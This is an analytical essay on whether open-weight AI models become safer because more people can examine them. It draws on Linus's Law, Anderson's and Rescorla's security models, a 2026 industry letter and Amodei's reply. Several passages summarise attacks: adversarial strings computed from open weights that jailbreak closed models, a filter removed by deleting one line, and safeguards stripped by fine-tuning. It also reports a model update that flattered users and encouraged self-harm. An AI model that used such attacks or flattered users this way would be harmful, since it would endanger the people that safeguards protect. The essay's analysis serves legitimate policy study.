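# Do open AI models become safer because more people can look for their flaws?

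## What is claimed, and the steps it depends on

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets other people use the model only through a product such as a chatbot, or through a programming interface (API) that lets their own software send requests and receive answers. One argument for open release is that it makes models safer, because if more well-meaning people can examine a model, they will find more of its flaws and somebody will fix them. This argument comes from open-source software, where anyone may read and change a program's code. A flaw here means any property of an AI system that its developer or users would want corrected, from a software bug to bias or unsafe behaviour.

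On 24 July 2026, a group of technology companies put this argument to American policymakers in an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 others signed on the first day, according to *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (Constantin, 2026). The list later grew to more than 200 organisations, including Google and OpenAI, which had not signed at first. The timing had to do with China. Shepard (2026) reported in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had unveiled an open-weight model a week earlier that it said rivalled the best American ones, and that policymakers in Washington had raised the possibility of a crackdown.

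Most of the letter concerns access, competition and customers' control over their own data. On safety, the signatories concede that a developer loses control of a model's weights once it releases them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They answer that closed models can also fail, in ways outsiders cannot detect, whereas a broad community can study how an open-weight model behaves, look for its vulnerabilities and build safeguards. (A safeguard is a measure meant to stop a model from giving harmful help, such as a trained refusal or a filter on its inputs and outputs.) They write that open-source software has already shown that "transparency can be more secure than obscurity". They cite no study or case in support, so their argument depends on the comparison with software.

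The letter's pages on safety mix two arguments that need different evidence. The first is that people who defend computer networks need capable models they can run themselves. A recent example is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, posted three days after the letter, closed AI tools blocked the forensic work, and Hugging Face then ran the open-weight model GLM 5.2 on its own machines to analyse more than 17,000 actions and contain the intrusion. This supports open models as tools, but it doesn't show whether GLM 5.2 itself became safer. The second argument is that outside scrutiny leaves the models themselves with fewer flaws than they would otherwise have.

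Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, was the only major frontier company that did not sign the letter, according to The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July in a post the company published. He accepts much of the letter, writing that open weights widen access, strengthen competition for at least some uses and give customers more control, and that models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He also denies that Anthropic has ever advocated a ban. But he disputes two assertions he finds in the letter: that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, and that broad access to capabilities necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely. In biology, for example, he argues that a sufficiently capable model might help someone turn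 a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defence would take years even in the best case. He wants mandatory testing of both open and closed models before release to settle such questions.

The two sides disagree less than their quarrel suggests. The letter's wording is that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety, which is weaker than Amodei's "necessarily". In his post, Amodei never denies that more people will look at an open model or that they will find things, but he doubts the conclusion drawn from this. On safeguards, he gives no example and says only that guardrails are very difficult to apply to open weights.

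Both sides also have money at stake. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* pointed out that a chip seller such as Nvidia gains from every additional model, while Anthropic and OpenAI earn their revenue from models that only they hold. In *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing*, Shepard and Eastland reported accusations that Anthropic was lobbying to hamper Chinese competitors, which Amodei denied.

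The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, gives a more measured version of the claim. It says that open release allows more people to study a model, test it for vulnerabilities and improve it, which makes the discovery of harmful flaws more likely, "though this is not guaranteed". The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), says that wider scrutiny helps to correct flaws in *future releases*. This suggests that the benefit goes mainly to the next model, and that people who have already downloaded the current one may see little of it.

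Other writers claim more. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a "scrutiny channel" through which open weights attract three kinds of outside work: red-teaming (testing a system as an adversary would, to find its failures), interpretability research (which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings), and safety benchmarking (scoring models on standard, repeatable tests). It argues that no single firm's safety team could match the scale or variety of this work by researchers worldwide. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, write partly from the developer's side, since one of the two organisations behind the framework, Z.AI, builds large models in China. They list a "broader evaluator pool" among the benefits of openness, and include in it regulators, civil society and downstream developers, who build products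 or modified models on a model that someone else released. A handful of good finds would support the fairly modest claim that outsiders make discovery more likely, but the claim that no firm could replace them is much harder to establish, because it requires knowing what the firm would have found by itself.

### Linus's Law

The standard text on the software precedent is *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, which the programmer Eric Raymond first presented at a Linux conference in May 1997. He wanted to explain why Linux, an operating system that volunteers led by Linus Torvalds were building over the internet, worked as well as it did. Most programmers at the time assumed that a small group should work on a program for months and release it only when few bugs remained. Torvalds released early versions often, in 1991 sometimes more than once a day, and let his users find the bugs.

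In the chapter *Release Early, Release Often*, Raymond summarized the explanation in the slogan "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow" and named it Linus's Law. A shallow bug is one that is easy for somebody to find and fix. The slogan is his informal version of a longer statement, which says that with enough beta-testers and co-developers, "almost every problem will be characterized quickly and the fix obvious to someone".

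The long form is weaker because it covers *almost* every problem, not all of them. It is also more demanding, because problems must be both understood and fixed, and because the crowd must include co-developers who can change the program as well as testers who run it and report problems. Torvalds insisted on the distinction between finding and fixing. He told Raymond that the person who finds a problem is usually not the one who understands it, and that he thought finding it was the bigger challenge. The claim also depends on who the contributors are as well as how many there are. Raymond added that contributors to an open-source project select themselves, and that anyone who cares enough to use the program, learn how it works, try to solve the problems they meet and produce a plausible fix probably has something useful to offer.

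In a section of *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* written three years after the original paper, Raymond (2002) argues that the method works because testers can see the source code. Users without the code report symptoms, and usually leave out the background and the steps a developer would need to reproduce the fault. If they have the code, they can report that a particular variable overflows under particular conditions, or that a particular line has a boundary error. The developer is working from the same code, so a quick look is often enough to produce a fix.

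Raymond also addresses the objection that coordination overwhelms large groups. If all N members of a project must talk to one another, there are N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so 100 people make 4,950 pairs. Raymond argues that open-source projects avoid this because a core of perhaps one to three developers makes the decisions, while a "halo" of often hundreds of contributors sends them reports and changes. With three people in the core and 97 outside it, each reporting to one core member, there are only 100 lines of communication, 3 within the core and 97 to it. For the most complex bugs, the number of people searching can matter more than their skill. One fault may produce several symptoms, and each symptom may lead back to it by a different route, some far easier than others. Many people trying different routes at once are likely to find an easy one soon, even if a single expert is better than any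 of them.

Raymond's main evidence for the law was that Linux had not collapsed under the weight of undiscovered bugs. That is a fair observation about one successful project, but it does not show how Linux compared with similar software that fewer people could read. His argument also concerns what might be called discrete bugs, which are self-contained faults with an identifiable cause and a definite fix. AI models have some of these, mostly in the ordinary software around them. But many of the flaws that worry people most are complex safety problems. These are unwanted behaviours that arise from training, have no single location in the system and may have no complete fix. One example is a model's habit of flattering its users, which a tester cannot report as an error on a particular line of code.

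### What an outsider can see and do

How far Raymond's mechanism applies to AI depends on what a developer releases, and the phrase "open-source AI" is misleading on this point. A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that turn an input into an output. A training program, rather than a person, adjusts them step by step while processing the training data, a very large collection of text, images or other material. Running the finished model requires a separate and much simpler program, the inference code. Programmers change ordinary software by editing its source code. The nearest counterparts in AI are the training data and the training code, and most developers who release weights release neither. Meta's Llama models, for instance, come with inference code but no training code, and under a restrictive licence, which is why Bengio and colleagues do not count them as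 open source.

Bengio and colleagues describe seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use to models released in full and without restrictions. Three of these levels matter most to someone looking for flaws.

| What the outsider has | What they can do | What remains out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| An API | Send inputs and study the outputs; with some developers, fine-tune the model (train it further on new examples) through the developer's own service | The model's internals, and any test that the developer's filters or terms of use block |
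| The weights | Run the model privately, fine-tune it freely, study its internal activity, design attacks from that knowledge, remove its safeguards | The data behind a given behaviour, and a repeat of the original training |
| A fully open release: weights, training data, training code and documentation | All of the above; also search the data for the origin of a behaviour and, with enough computing power, train the model again with changes | Little in principle, though the cost of retraining excludes most people |

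In Raymond's terms, the API user is the tester who can only report symptoms. A researcher with access to the weights can do considerably more. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026) notes that such access lets researchers outside the companies mount stronger attacks and interpret models more thoroughly. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points to the independent safety research that followed the release of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model close to the frontier of its day. Researchers with the weights also have a copy that will not change halfway through a study. However, testers and developers cannot read weights together as they can source code. Fully open models such as OLMo come closest to meeting the conditions Raymond described, but they are a small part of what people mean when they argue about open AI.

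Size also limits how many people can examine a model. Tse and colleagues observe that running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, and conclude that misuse of these models will be concentrated among well-resourced attackers. Scrutiny must be concentrated in the same way, because a university group that cannot afford to run a frontier model gains very little from being allowed to download it.

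Developers can also give outsiders more than API access without releasing a model's weights. Under controlled access, selected people can, for example, fine-tune a closed model or inspect its internals on agreed conditions. Any safety benefit of open weights has to be compared with that of controlled access, as well as with that of a closed model that outsiders can use only through an API.

### The six steps

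Programmers have long known that publishing code doesn't guarantee that anyone will review it. David Wheeler's *Secure Programming for Linux and Unix HOWTO*, a guide from the early 2000s, sets three conditions for openness to make a program more secure: people must review the code, they must know what to look for, and fixes must be made quickly and reach users. The argument for open AI models depends on a slightly longer series of steps: the developer grants access, a larger number of capable people look for flaws, they find some that others would have missed, they report them, someone makes a fix, and users adopt it.

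The evidence on access is the most straightforward, because it consists of what developers have released and under what licences, and what the owners of closed models allow selected outsiders to do. If a researcher could have found a flaw without the weights, for example through an API, its discovery is no argument for releasing them.

People don't necessarily look for flaws in a model just because they have access to it. Wheeler wrote that a program may get little review because it is obscure, has few developers or uses a rare programming language, and AI models surely have their own versions of these problems. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face when Casper and colleagues wrote, but download counts don't show how many people examined the model. Better evidence would be a count of good-faith contributors (people outside the developer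 who look for flaws in order to get them reported or fixed), along with a record of which models they study and what they publish.

It is hardest to establish whether these people find flaws that others would have missed, because that depends on what the developer's own staff and paid testers would have caught. Several kinds of evidence are relevant, all of them indirect. Mathematical models of attackers and defenders give conditions under which extra searchers help. Statistics on software show whether code with more contributors, or code that anyone can read, has fewer security holes. Public contests in which many people attack the same AI model can show how much each additional participant adds.

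A flaw that someone has found must still be reported to someone who can act on it. In software, the usual channel is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder privately tells those who can fix the flaw before making it public. Some companies add a bug bounty, a standing offer to pay outsiders for valid reports. Both work only if goodwill or the payment persuades the finder to report. Wheeler points out that a finder may exploit the flaw instead, and that even conscientious people sometimes fail to report what they find. Wheeler's example is OpenBSD, an operating system known for careful security review, whose developers did not always report the flaws they found in other people's code, so a flaw could be fixed in one system and remain in another. A developer that releases open weights is less able to notice unreported flaws, because it cannot observe what people do with their copies. Evidence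 on this step could come from software case histories and AI companies' disclosure records.

The comparison with open-source software is weakest for repair. Raymond expected the fix for a bug to be obvious to someone, and that may well be true of a discrete bug in the code around a model. But a complex safety problem has no close equivalent of the small, checkable correction that a volunteer sends to a software project. The developer may have to retrain the model, or add a filter that anyone with the weights can switch off. The record of what developers did after outsiders reported flaws is better evidence on this point than any analogy.

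The argument also depends on users adopting the improved version of a model. This step is easy to forget because users of a closed model get every change the host makes. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a better version but, as Bengio and colleagues note, cannot guarantee that anyone will switch. Casper and colleagues give two examples from OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and went back to an earlier version after outside evaluation found that the update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, because copies were already on other people's machines. The GPT-4o case also complicates the argument for open release, because outsiders found a serious flaw and got it removed without having the weights. The best evidence on this step would be data on which versions downstream developers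 run.

Because the steps form a chain, a gain at one can be lost at another. Suppose, with invented figures, that open release raises the chance of someone finding a given flaw from 50% to 80%, and that every flaw found is reported and fixed. If all users of the closed model receive the fix but only half of those running the open one install it, the expected share of users protected is 50% for the closed model and 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% for the open one. If 70% install it, the open model's share rises to 56%, above the closed model's. So showing that outsiders find more flaws would not be enough to show that users end up safer.

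The sum also leaves out Amodei's second objection, which is about people who intend harm. Good-faith contributors' work protects people only if all six steps go right, whereas an attacker with a copy of the weights and the skill to alter them can start on the day of release.

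## Theory: when more searchers make a system safer

Suppose a system has a flaw, and everyone who examines the system has the same small probability p of finding the flaw. If n searchers work independently, they all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one of them finds it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.001, a single searcher is almost certain to fail, but 1,000 searchers have a 63% chance of success and 3,000 have a 95% chance. This is about the simplest mathematical form of Linus's Law, and it doesn't require any of the searchers to be especially good.

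The formula also shows the limits of adding searchers. The first 1,000 add 63 percentage points, but the next 2,000 add only 32. For an obscure flaw, where p is one in a million, 3,000 searchers have a 0.3% chance of finding it, and reaching 95% would take about three million. Extra searchers therefore help most with flaws of medium difficulty, which ten employees would probably miss but several thousand outsiders would probably find.

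### Searchers who think alike

This assumes that the searchers are independent, which they are not if they use the same tools and have learned the same habits. Suppose the usual search method cannot find half of a system's flaws, and each searcher using it has a 0.002 chance of finding any given flaw in the other half. The average chance per searcher is still 0.001, but 1,000 searchers now have a 43% chance of finding a flaw picked at random, instead of 63%. With 3,000 searchers the chance is 49.9%, and it can never exceed 50% however many more join. Adding 100 people who use the same method to the 3,000 raises the chance by about 0.02 percentage points, whereas adding 100 who use a different method, and who each have a 0.002 chance of finding any given flaw that the first group cannot, raises it by 9 points.

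These numbers are invented, but testers see the same pattern in practice. In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson notes that one person may test a program until it appears very reliable, only for a second tester to find several bugs quickly. According to a theory he developed with Robert Brady and Robin Ball, this happens because each tester chooses somewhat different inputs, and so exposes the program to conditions that nobody else has created. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) uses this idea to model bug bounties. In the model, a searcher who has found one bug goes on to find another with a fixed probability β, which is less than one, so the expected total is 1/(1 − β). If β is 0.8, the expected total is five bugs, and a company that wants more has to recruit someone else. The model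 is consistent with their data from 35 bounty programmes.

We can't learn much from the number of people examining an AI model unless we also know how they work. Thousands of people who run the same published tests and try the same well-known tricks may find fewer new flaws than a few dozen who work in other fields or speak other languages.

### Anderson's symmetry result

Openness also lets more attackers search for flaws, and the detection formula applies to them too. In a well-known 2002 paper, Anderson showed that, under standard assumptions about how software improves with testing, making flaws easier to find helps attackers and defenders equally.

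Anderson starts with a large program with many bugs, some of which cause failures far more often than others. A bug that causes a failure in any one random test with a small probability ε survives t tests with a probability of about e^(−εt), so after t tests it contributes ε·e^(−εt), on average, to the program's failure rate. Bugs with a high ε disappear early, and a long tail of rare ones remains. Using an argument from statistical mechanics, Anderson shows that the remaining bugs' contributions add up to roughly K/t over a wide range of t, where K is a constant that depends on the initial quality of the code. (If the number of bugs with a rate near ε is proportional to K/ε, the sum becomes the integral of K·e^(−εt) over all ε, which is exactly K/t.) Within that range, doubling the amount of testing roughly halves the failure rate. Engineers had already observed in the 1980s that a large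 system would run for 100,000 hours between failures only after at least that many hours of testing.

Now suppose that hiding the source code makes every bug λ times harder to find. Anderson's later version of the argument, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* (2005), cites an estimate that λ is between 3 and 5 for mature software. With λ = 5 and K = 1, the results after 10,000 hours of testing are as follows.

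| Who has the source code | What the testing is worth, in hours with the code | Hours an attacker then needs, on average, to find a bug |
|---|---|---|
| Testers and attackers | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Neither | 2,000 | 2,000 × 5 = 10,000 |
| Testers only | 10,000 | 10,000 × 5 = 50,000 |

If nobody has the code, testers and attackers both find bugs more slowly by the same factor, λ. The testers leave more bugs behind, but the attacker takes longer to find them, and the two effects cancel. Testing for time t is only as effective as testing for t/λ with the code, which raises the failure rate from K/t to λK/t, and the attacker's slower search divides that by λ, bringing it back to K/t.

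The bottom row looks more like real commercial software, since a company's own staff can read its code. But Anderson argues that outsiders soon account for most of the effective testing. Dozens of testers may work with the code for months, and then tens of thousands of customers may try a preliminary version without it. Even if λ were 100, 30,000 customers would do as much as 300 people with the code. A closed AI model also starts in the bottom row, because the developer's staff can use the weights and attackers cannot. The developer keeps more of that advantage when less of the effective searching happens outside the company, and outsiders may do very little of that searching for flaws that are hard to find without the weights.

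Anderson's result depends on four stated assumptions: there are enough bugs for statistics to apply, they are independent and follow the same distribution, testers find them at random, and someone fixes each bug as soon as a tester finds it. The last assumption matters most for open-weight AI, because openness helps defenders as much as attackers only if fixes reach users. Suppose a developer does the equivalent of 10,000 hours of testing before releasing a model, and nobody installs any fixes afterwards. Good-faith searchers can then go on finding flaws for years without making the copies already in use any safer, so an attacker with the weights still needs only 10,000 hours. If the developer had kept the weights, the attacker would have needed 50,000.

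Anderson did not claim that open and closed systems are equally secure in practice. He compared his theorem to the economic theorem that, under ideal conditions, every well-behaved type of auction raises the same revenue. Real auctions raise very different amounts, and the theorem is useful because it directs attention to the conditions that make them differ. Several of the conditions Anderson lists favour openness. Programmers who know that strangers will read their code may write it more carefully, which lowers K. Users of open systems may be more willing and able to report problems, which makes each hour of use more valuable as testing. Companies can also be poor at acting on what they learn. Anderson's team had dealt with vendors who kept quiet about bugs until bad publicity forced them to act, and one vendor spent a nine-month grace period arguing over which of its departments was to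 blame.

Other conditions favour secrecy, at least for a time. When a researcher publishes a new type of attack, checking whether it works may be simple on a program whose code is public and take much more work on a closed one. Attackers can also concentrate on a dull component that volunteers neglect. Anderson gives the example of the smartcard drivers in Linux, which a hostile government might study far more closely than the community does. Bugs are also not always independent. For about 20 years, banks had protected cash-machine PINs with specialised processors that few people outside the industry had examined. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective. That case can support either side, since obscurity protected the processors for two decades but also left the banks with a design full of related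 faults.

### One missed flaw can be enough

Helping attackers and good-faith searchers equally does not give them equal chances of success, because attackers need to find only one flaw first, while good-faith searchers need to find every flaw first. Suppose good-faith searchers are so much more numerous or skilled that they have a 95% chance of finding any given flaw before attackers do. If there are 20 such flaws and the outcomes are independent, the chance that they find all 20 first is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. In the other 64% of cases, attackers find at least one first. To have a 95% chance of finding all 20 first, good-faith searchers would need about a 99.7% chance for each flaw.

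Anderson gives a more extreme case, a system with a million bugs, each of which turns up on average once in a billion hours. An attacker who can use any of them needs about 1,000 hours to find one. A defender who spends a million hours will find around 1,000 bugs, but the chance that the attacker's bug is among them is only about one in a thousand. A large number of obscure flaws therefore favours the attacker, even when the defender searches a thousand times as long.

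The benefit of having more searchers depends on how much harm a single remaining flaw allows. If a model gives biased answers in 20 situations and outsiders get 19 of them corrected, users have most of the benefit. But if the 20 flaws are ways around a safeguard against helping with biological weapons, and 19 are fixed, the last one may be all an attacker needs if it works reliably. The argument that more searchers make a model safer is therefore weaker for the most dangerous capabilities than for everyday faults.

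### Does finding flaws use up the supply?

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), the security researcher Eric Rescorla questioned whether finding and fixing flaws makes software safer. If a program contains a huge number of security holes, removing a few hardly affects an attacker's chances of finding another. Announcing the holes also reveals them to attackers, who can then exploit them against anyone who has not yet installed the fix.

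He set this out as a choice for someone who is the first to find a hole. If she reports it, the vendor publishes a fix, and attackers use what they learn from the announcement against machines without it. Call the cost of those intrusions C_pub. If she keeps quiet, nothing happens unless an attacker finds the same hole independently, which has a probability of p_r. In that case the attacker exploits it in secret for a while, at a cost of C_priv, until somebody notices, and then the public phase follows anyway. Reporting reduces the expected harm only if

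p_r × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub.

Suppose the secret phase does a quarter as much damage as the public one. Reporting a hole then reduces expected damage only if p_r is above 1/1.25, or 80%. If the stock of holes is large and people find them at random, p_r will be far below 80%. The blog Freedom to Tinker (2004), which discussed the paper, gave a rule of thumb of one serious security bug per 3,000 lines of commercial code. A product of 30 million lines would have 10,000 of them, so fixing 100 would remove 1%.

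Rescorla used a public database of vulnerabilities, including those in two open and two closed operating systems, to look for signs that the supply of undiscovered flaws was running down. He found no clear decline in the rate of discovery for any of the four systems. Even with assumptions that favoured depletion, the shortest half-life he could get from the data as a whole was about two and a half years. He concluded that the evidence did not show enough improvement in security to justify the effort of finding flaws, although he did not claim to have proved it useless. He limited his argument to routine reports of familiar kinds of flaw, and accepted that research into new kinds might well be worthwhile.

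Whelan (2004) soon replied in *Paper announcement*, a message to a security mailing list, comparing Rescorla to a man in a leaking ship who stops bailing because the water level has not gone down. The comparison works well for a product that keeps gaining new code and new bugs, but less well for the individual releases Rescorla studied, which had all their security holes from the start. On another mailing list, Ariel Waissbein told Rescorla that the real benefit comes when the security community learns from its mistakes and works out general solutions, an effect that a count of remaining holes would miss.

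Thor Simon disputed the argument's assumption about the probability p_r. He wrote that to accept the argument, he would have to believe that the bugs he found were uncorrelated with those other people were likely to find, and his experience had taught him the opposite. Rescorla replied that independent rediscovery was an open question that needed more study. Ozment examined the question in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005), using better data on OpenBSD and evidence from Microsoft's products. He found that depletion could not be ruled out and that different people often found the same vulnerability within a fairly short time. He later lowered the estimate of depletion, but still found that reports of vulnerabilities in OpenBSD's older code were declining.

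The question stayed open for a long time, and as late as 2017 the Belfer Center's *Taking Stock* noted how little academic work there was on rediscovery. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) frames the issue more usefully: the value of a report depends on how severe the flaw is and how likely attackers were to exploit it before another well-meaning person reported it.

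Simon's point is in tension with the case for diversity. A crowd finds more flaws when its members search differently from one another, but a report prevents an attack only if an attacker would have found the same flaw. The ideal good-faith searchers would therefore differ from one another but, as a group, search much as attackers do. A thousand volunteers who find faults that no criminal would look for may improve a system's quality without making it much harder to attack.

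Rescorla pointed out in a footnote that his inequality can give different results for open and closed systems. If a vendor can fix a hole without revealing it, most of C_pub disappears, and finding holes may be worthwhile after all. He thought such secret fixes were generally impossible with open-source software but might be possible with closed software. Likewise, the owner of a closed AI model can change it on its own servers without saying why, whereas the developer of an open-weight model has to publish the improved weights, and anyone can compare them with the old ones to look for changes.

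### Shevlane and Dafoe's five factors

These models assume that a flaw stops mattering once someone finds and fixes it. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), by Shevlane and Dafoe, examines when that assumption is reasonable. They wrote it after a dispute over GPT-2, a text-generating model whose larger versions OpenAI initially withheld in February 2019 for fear of misuse. Both OpenAI and its critics took their arguments from the long debate about when to publish software vulnerabilities, and Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that those arguments applied to AI. Their five-factor framework is mainly about research that people might deliberately misuse, but they suggest in an appendix that it also suits technology with unintended defects. A useful test case for AI is a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to provide help that its safeguards should refuse.

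Publishing something matters less if attackers and defenders would have known it anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe think this is likely for software bugs, because finding a vulnerability is normally easier than making a scientific discovery and there is a constant supply of new ones. Attackers therefore gain relatively little from disclosure. In AI, a state may have researchers who could repeat published work, but many other wrongdoers don't. The defenders are often large technology companies, which are the most likely to make the discovery themselves. Anyone using a chatbot might stumble upon a jailbreak that relies on clever wording, but other jailbreaks are harder to find. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack in which researchers used the weights of two open models to compute strings of characters that made the models obey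 harmful requests. The strings also worked on closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, so access to open weights exposed a weakness in models whose weights outsiders didn't have.

People often defend publication by arguing that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe exclude this argument from their assessment because they think researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. That is reasonable advice for setting a norm, but if a rival has already released a similar model, a single developer's decision about its own release may make almost no difference.

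Knowledge also has to be usable to help anyone. Publication helps people most when they are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", capable enough to use the knowledge but not capable enough to have discovered it. Ready-made exploit code extends that zone to attackers with hardly any expertise. Model weights similarly help people who could never have paid for the training. According to Seger and colleagues, anyone can disable the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion by deleting a single line of code, and a graduate-level course in machine learning is enough preparation for fine-tuning a model. The weights also let defenders test attacks that they could otherwise only guess at. But using what they learn to make a model more robust generally takes more skill and computing power than switching off a filter.

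The third factor is how many *additional* people will work on a solution once the knowledge is public. The case for open source is strongest here, because anyone who reads about a bug in an open program can try to write the patch. With open weights, academic researchers can likewise try out new defences against a jailbreak instead of only reporting it. The cost of running the largest models again limits how many people can take part, and people who only collect or use jailbreaks do not count towards this factor.

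This work makes a system safer only if the flaws it finds can be fixed. Programmers can often write a patch for a software vulnerability within weeks, and the patch removes the vulnerability completely. Seger and colleagues give several reasons why flaws in AI models are harder to fix. Developers do not understand the inner workings of advanced models well enough to locate the source of many failures. Models may learn biases from their training data that nobody can entirely remove. Their outputs are partly random, so it is hard to exclude every bad one. Models also cannot reliably distinguish malicious instructions hidden in a text from ordinary input, so it is difficult to block those instructions without blocking ordinary input too. Training a model to refuse one jailbreak may leave it open to a slightly different one.

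Sometimes the weakness is in people's habits rather than in the model. Shevlane and Dafoe cite criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The attack worked because people recognise each other by voice, a useful habit that no company can patch. Software that detects artificial speech might help, but using it could mean monitoring everyone's calls, and attackers can train their systems to evade detectors. Researchers who built Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, found that the articles left after a detector had filtered its output were harder to detect. More scrutiny of the speech model itself would do little to protect people from such calls.

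Finally, a solution has to spread. A change to a website takes effect at once, and much downloaded software updates itself. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a 2003 discovery, in which a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from any one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, and building owners would have had to replace their locks one by one. A closed AI model resembles the website, while an open-weight model is closer to the locks because its users may never switch to a better version.

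Most of these comparisons suggest that open scrutiny suits AI flaws less well than software bugs. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication in AI will do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. They call their analysis preliminary and incomplete. They consider only the security benefits of openness, and they list considerations without quantifying them, so they cannot say how much a large increase in helpers should count against a solution that spreads slowly. "AI" also covers too many things for a single verdict, since the balance may differ for a research paper, a set of weights and an easy-to-use tool. Seger and colleagues apply the same five factors to more capable models and reach a similar conclusion, which they also call tentative, partly because people may develop better defences. The framework best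 supports the claim that openness is likely to do less for security in AI than in software. Whether openness helps or harms security overall for a particular model is much less certain.

### Discrete bugs and complex safety problems

The differences between AI and software also depend on the kind of flaw. Seger and colleagues distinguish discrete bugs, such as interface glitches, data leaks and faulty log-in checks, from complex safety problems. The complex problems include abilities that appear in a large model but not in smaller versions, and abilities that stay hidden until someone finds the right prompt or connects the model to other software. People sometimes discover new abilities many months after a model's release.

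Seger and colleagues argue that open release helps less with discrete bugs, the flaws for which Raymond devised his law, than with other flaws. More searchers do help find discrete bugs, they say, but a company can attract many searchers by paying bounties to people who use the product in the normal way, and it can usually fix the bugs they report cheaply itself. They concede that outsiders without full access will miss some bugs, and that open release also lets downstream developers write patches and send them back.

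Complex safety problems need a large and varied group of searchers because nobody knows in advance what to look for. They also need deeper access, since some behaviours appear only after somebody has modified the weights. A person who can only send prompts has p = 0 for a flaw of this kind, so the detection formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ gives zero however many such people search. A few hundred researchers who can fine-tune the model can therefore find flaws that no number of ordinary users could, although some closed developers also allow fine-tuning within limits. An attacker who has the weights can use the same method to bring out dangerous abilities. Outsiders are also least able to repair the flaws that open weights do most to help them find.

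## Statistical studies of software security

Researchers have tested Linus's Law, usually by counting the people who worked on each part of a program and checking where vulnerabilities turned up. Most counted the people who changed the code, because open-source projects automatically record who made each change but not who read each file.

The argument for open AI models depends mainly on people who inspect a system without changing it. Outsiders can alter their own copies of an open-weight model, but normally not the version the developer publishes. People who change code can introduce new flaws as well as remove old ones, whereas inspectors at worst find nothing and waste some of the maintainers' time. So even if code with many authors turns out to be less secure, it doesn't follow that code with many readers is less secure too.

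### Files that many developers changed

The best-known test is *Secure open source collaboration* (2009), in which Meneely and Williams examined Red Hat's version of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. They counted the developers who had changed each file before release, then checked whether anyone had later found a vulnerability in it. Their follow-up, *Strengthening the empirical analysis of the relationship between Linus' Law and software security* (2010), added 18 months of newly discovered Linux vulnerabilities and repeated the analysis on two more open-source projects, the programming language PHP and the network analysis tool Wireshark. Meneely's 2011 dissertation, *Investigating the Relationship between Developer Collaboration and Software Security*, gives the full figures.

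| | Linux kernel | PHP | Wireshark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 557 | 84 | 19 |
| Files they changed in the 16 to 24 months before release | 10,454 | 776 | 2,541 |
| Files with a vulnerability found after release | 284 | 44 | 67 |
| Average number of developers: vulnerable files | 5.0 | 6 | 6 |
| Average number of developers: other files | 2.2 | 1 | 3 |
| Average number of changes: vulnerable files | 14.2 | 18 | 13 |
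| Average number of changes: other files | 4.0 | 2 | 4 |

In all three projects, vulnerable files had more developers than other files, which is the opposite of what would be expected if more developers made a file safer. The differences were far too large to be due to chance. In the kernel, 44% of files changed by nine or more developers were vulnerable, compared with fewer than 3% of the rest. Williams (2020) later told an audience that files with six or more developers were four times as likely to have a vulnerability, and that this was "not quite what Linus' Law says".

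However, the 44% figure covers only the kernel files with nine or more developers, of which there were about 60. About 27 of them were vulnerable, which was only 9.5% of all the vulnerable files. A project that checked only the files with the most developers would therefore miss most of its vulnerable files.

Meneely offers two explanations. One is that having too many developers can make a file less secure, because those who are also working on many other files may not give it enough attention. Files with this pattern were more likely to be vulnerable. The other explanation is closer to Raymond's view. Files were also more likely to be vulnerable when the groups of developers who changed them otherwise had little to do with each other, which Meneely takes as a sign that the groups had not pooled their different perspectives. He suspects there is a "sweet spot" between too few developers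 and too many, but notes that nobody had yet looked for its lower end.

A simpler explanation is that the vulnerable files had changed more often. If every change to a file had a 1% chance of introducing a vulnerability, whoever made it, a file with 4 changes would have about a 4% chance of being vulnerable, and a file with 33 changes would have a 28% chance. In the kernel, 36% of the files with 33 or more changes were vulnerable. Files that change often also tend to have more developers, so a pattern much like the observed one could appear even if the number of developers had no effect.

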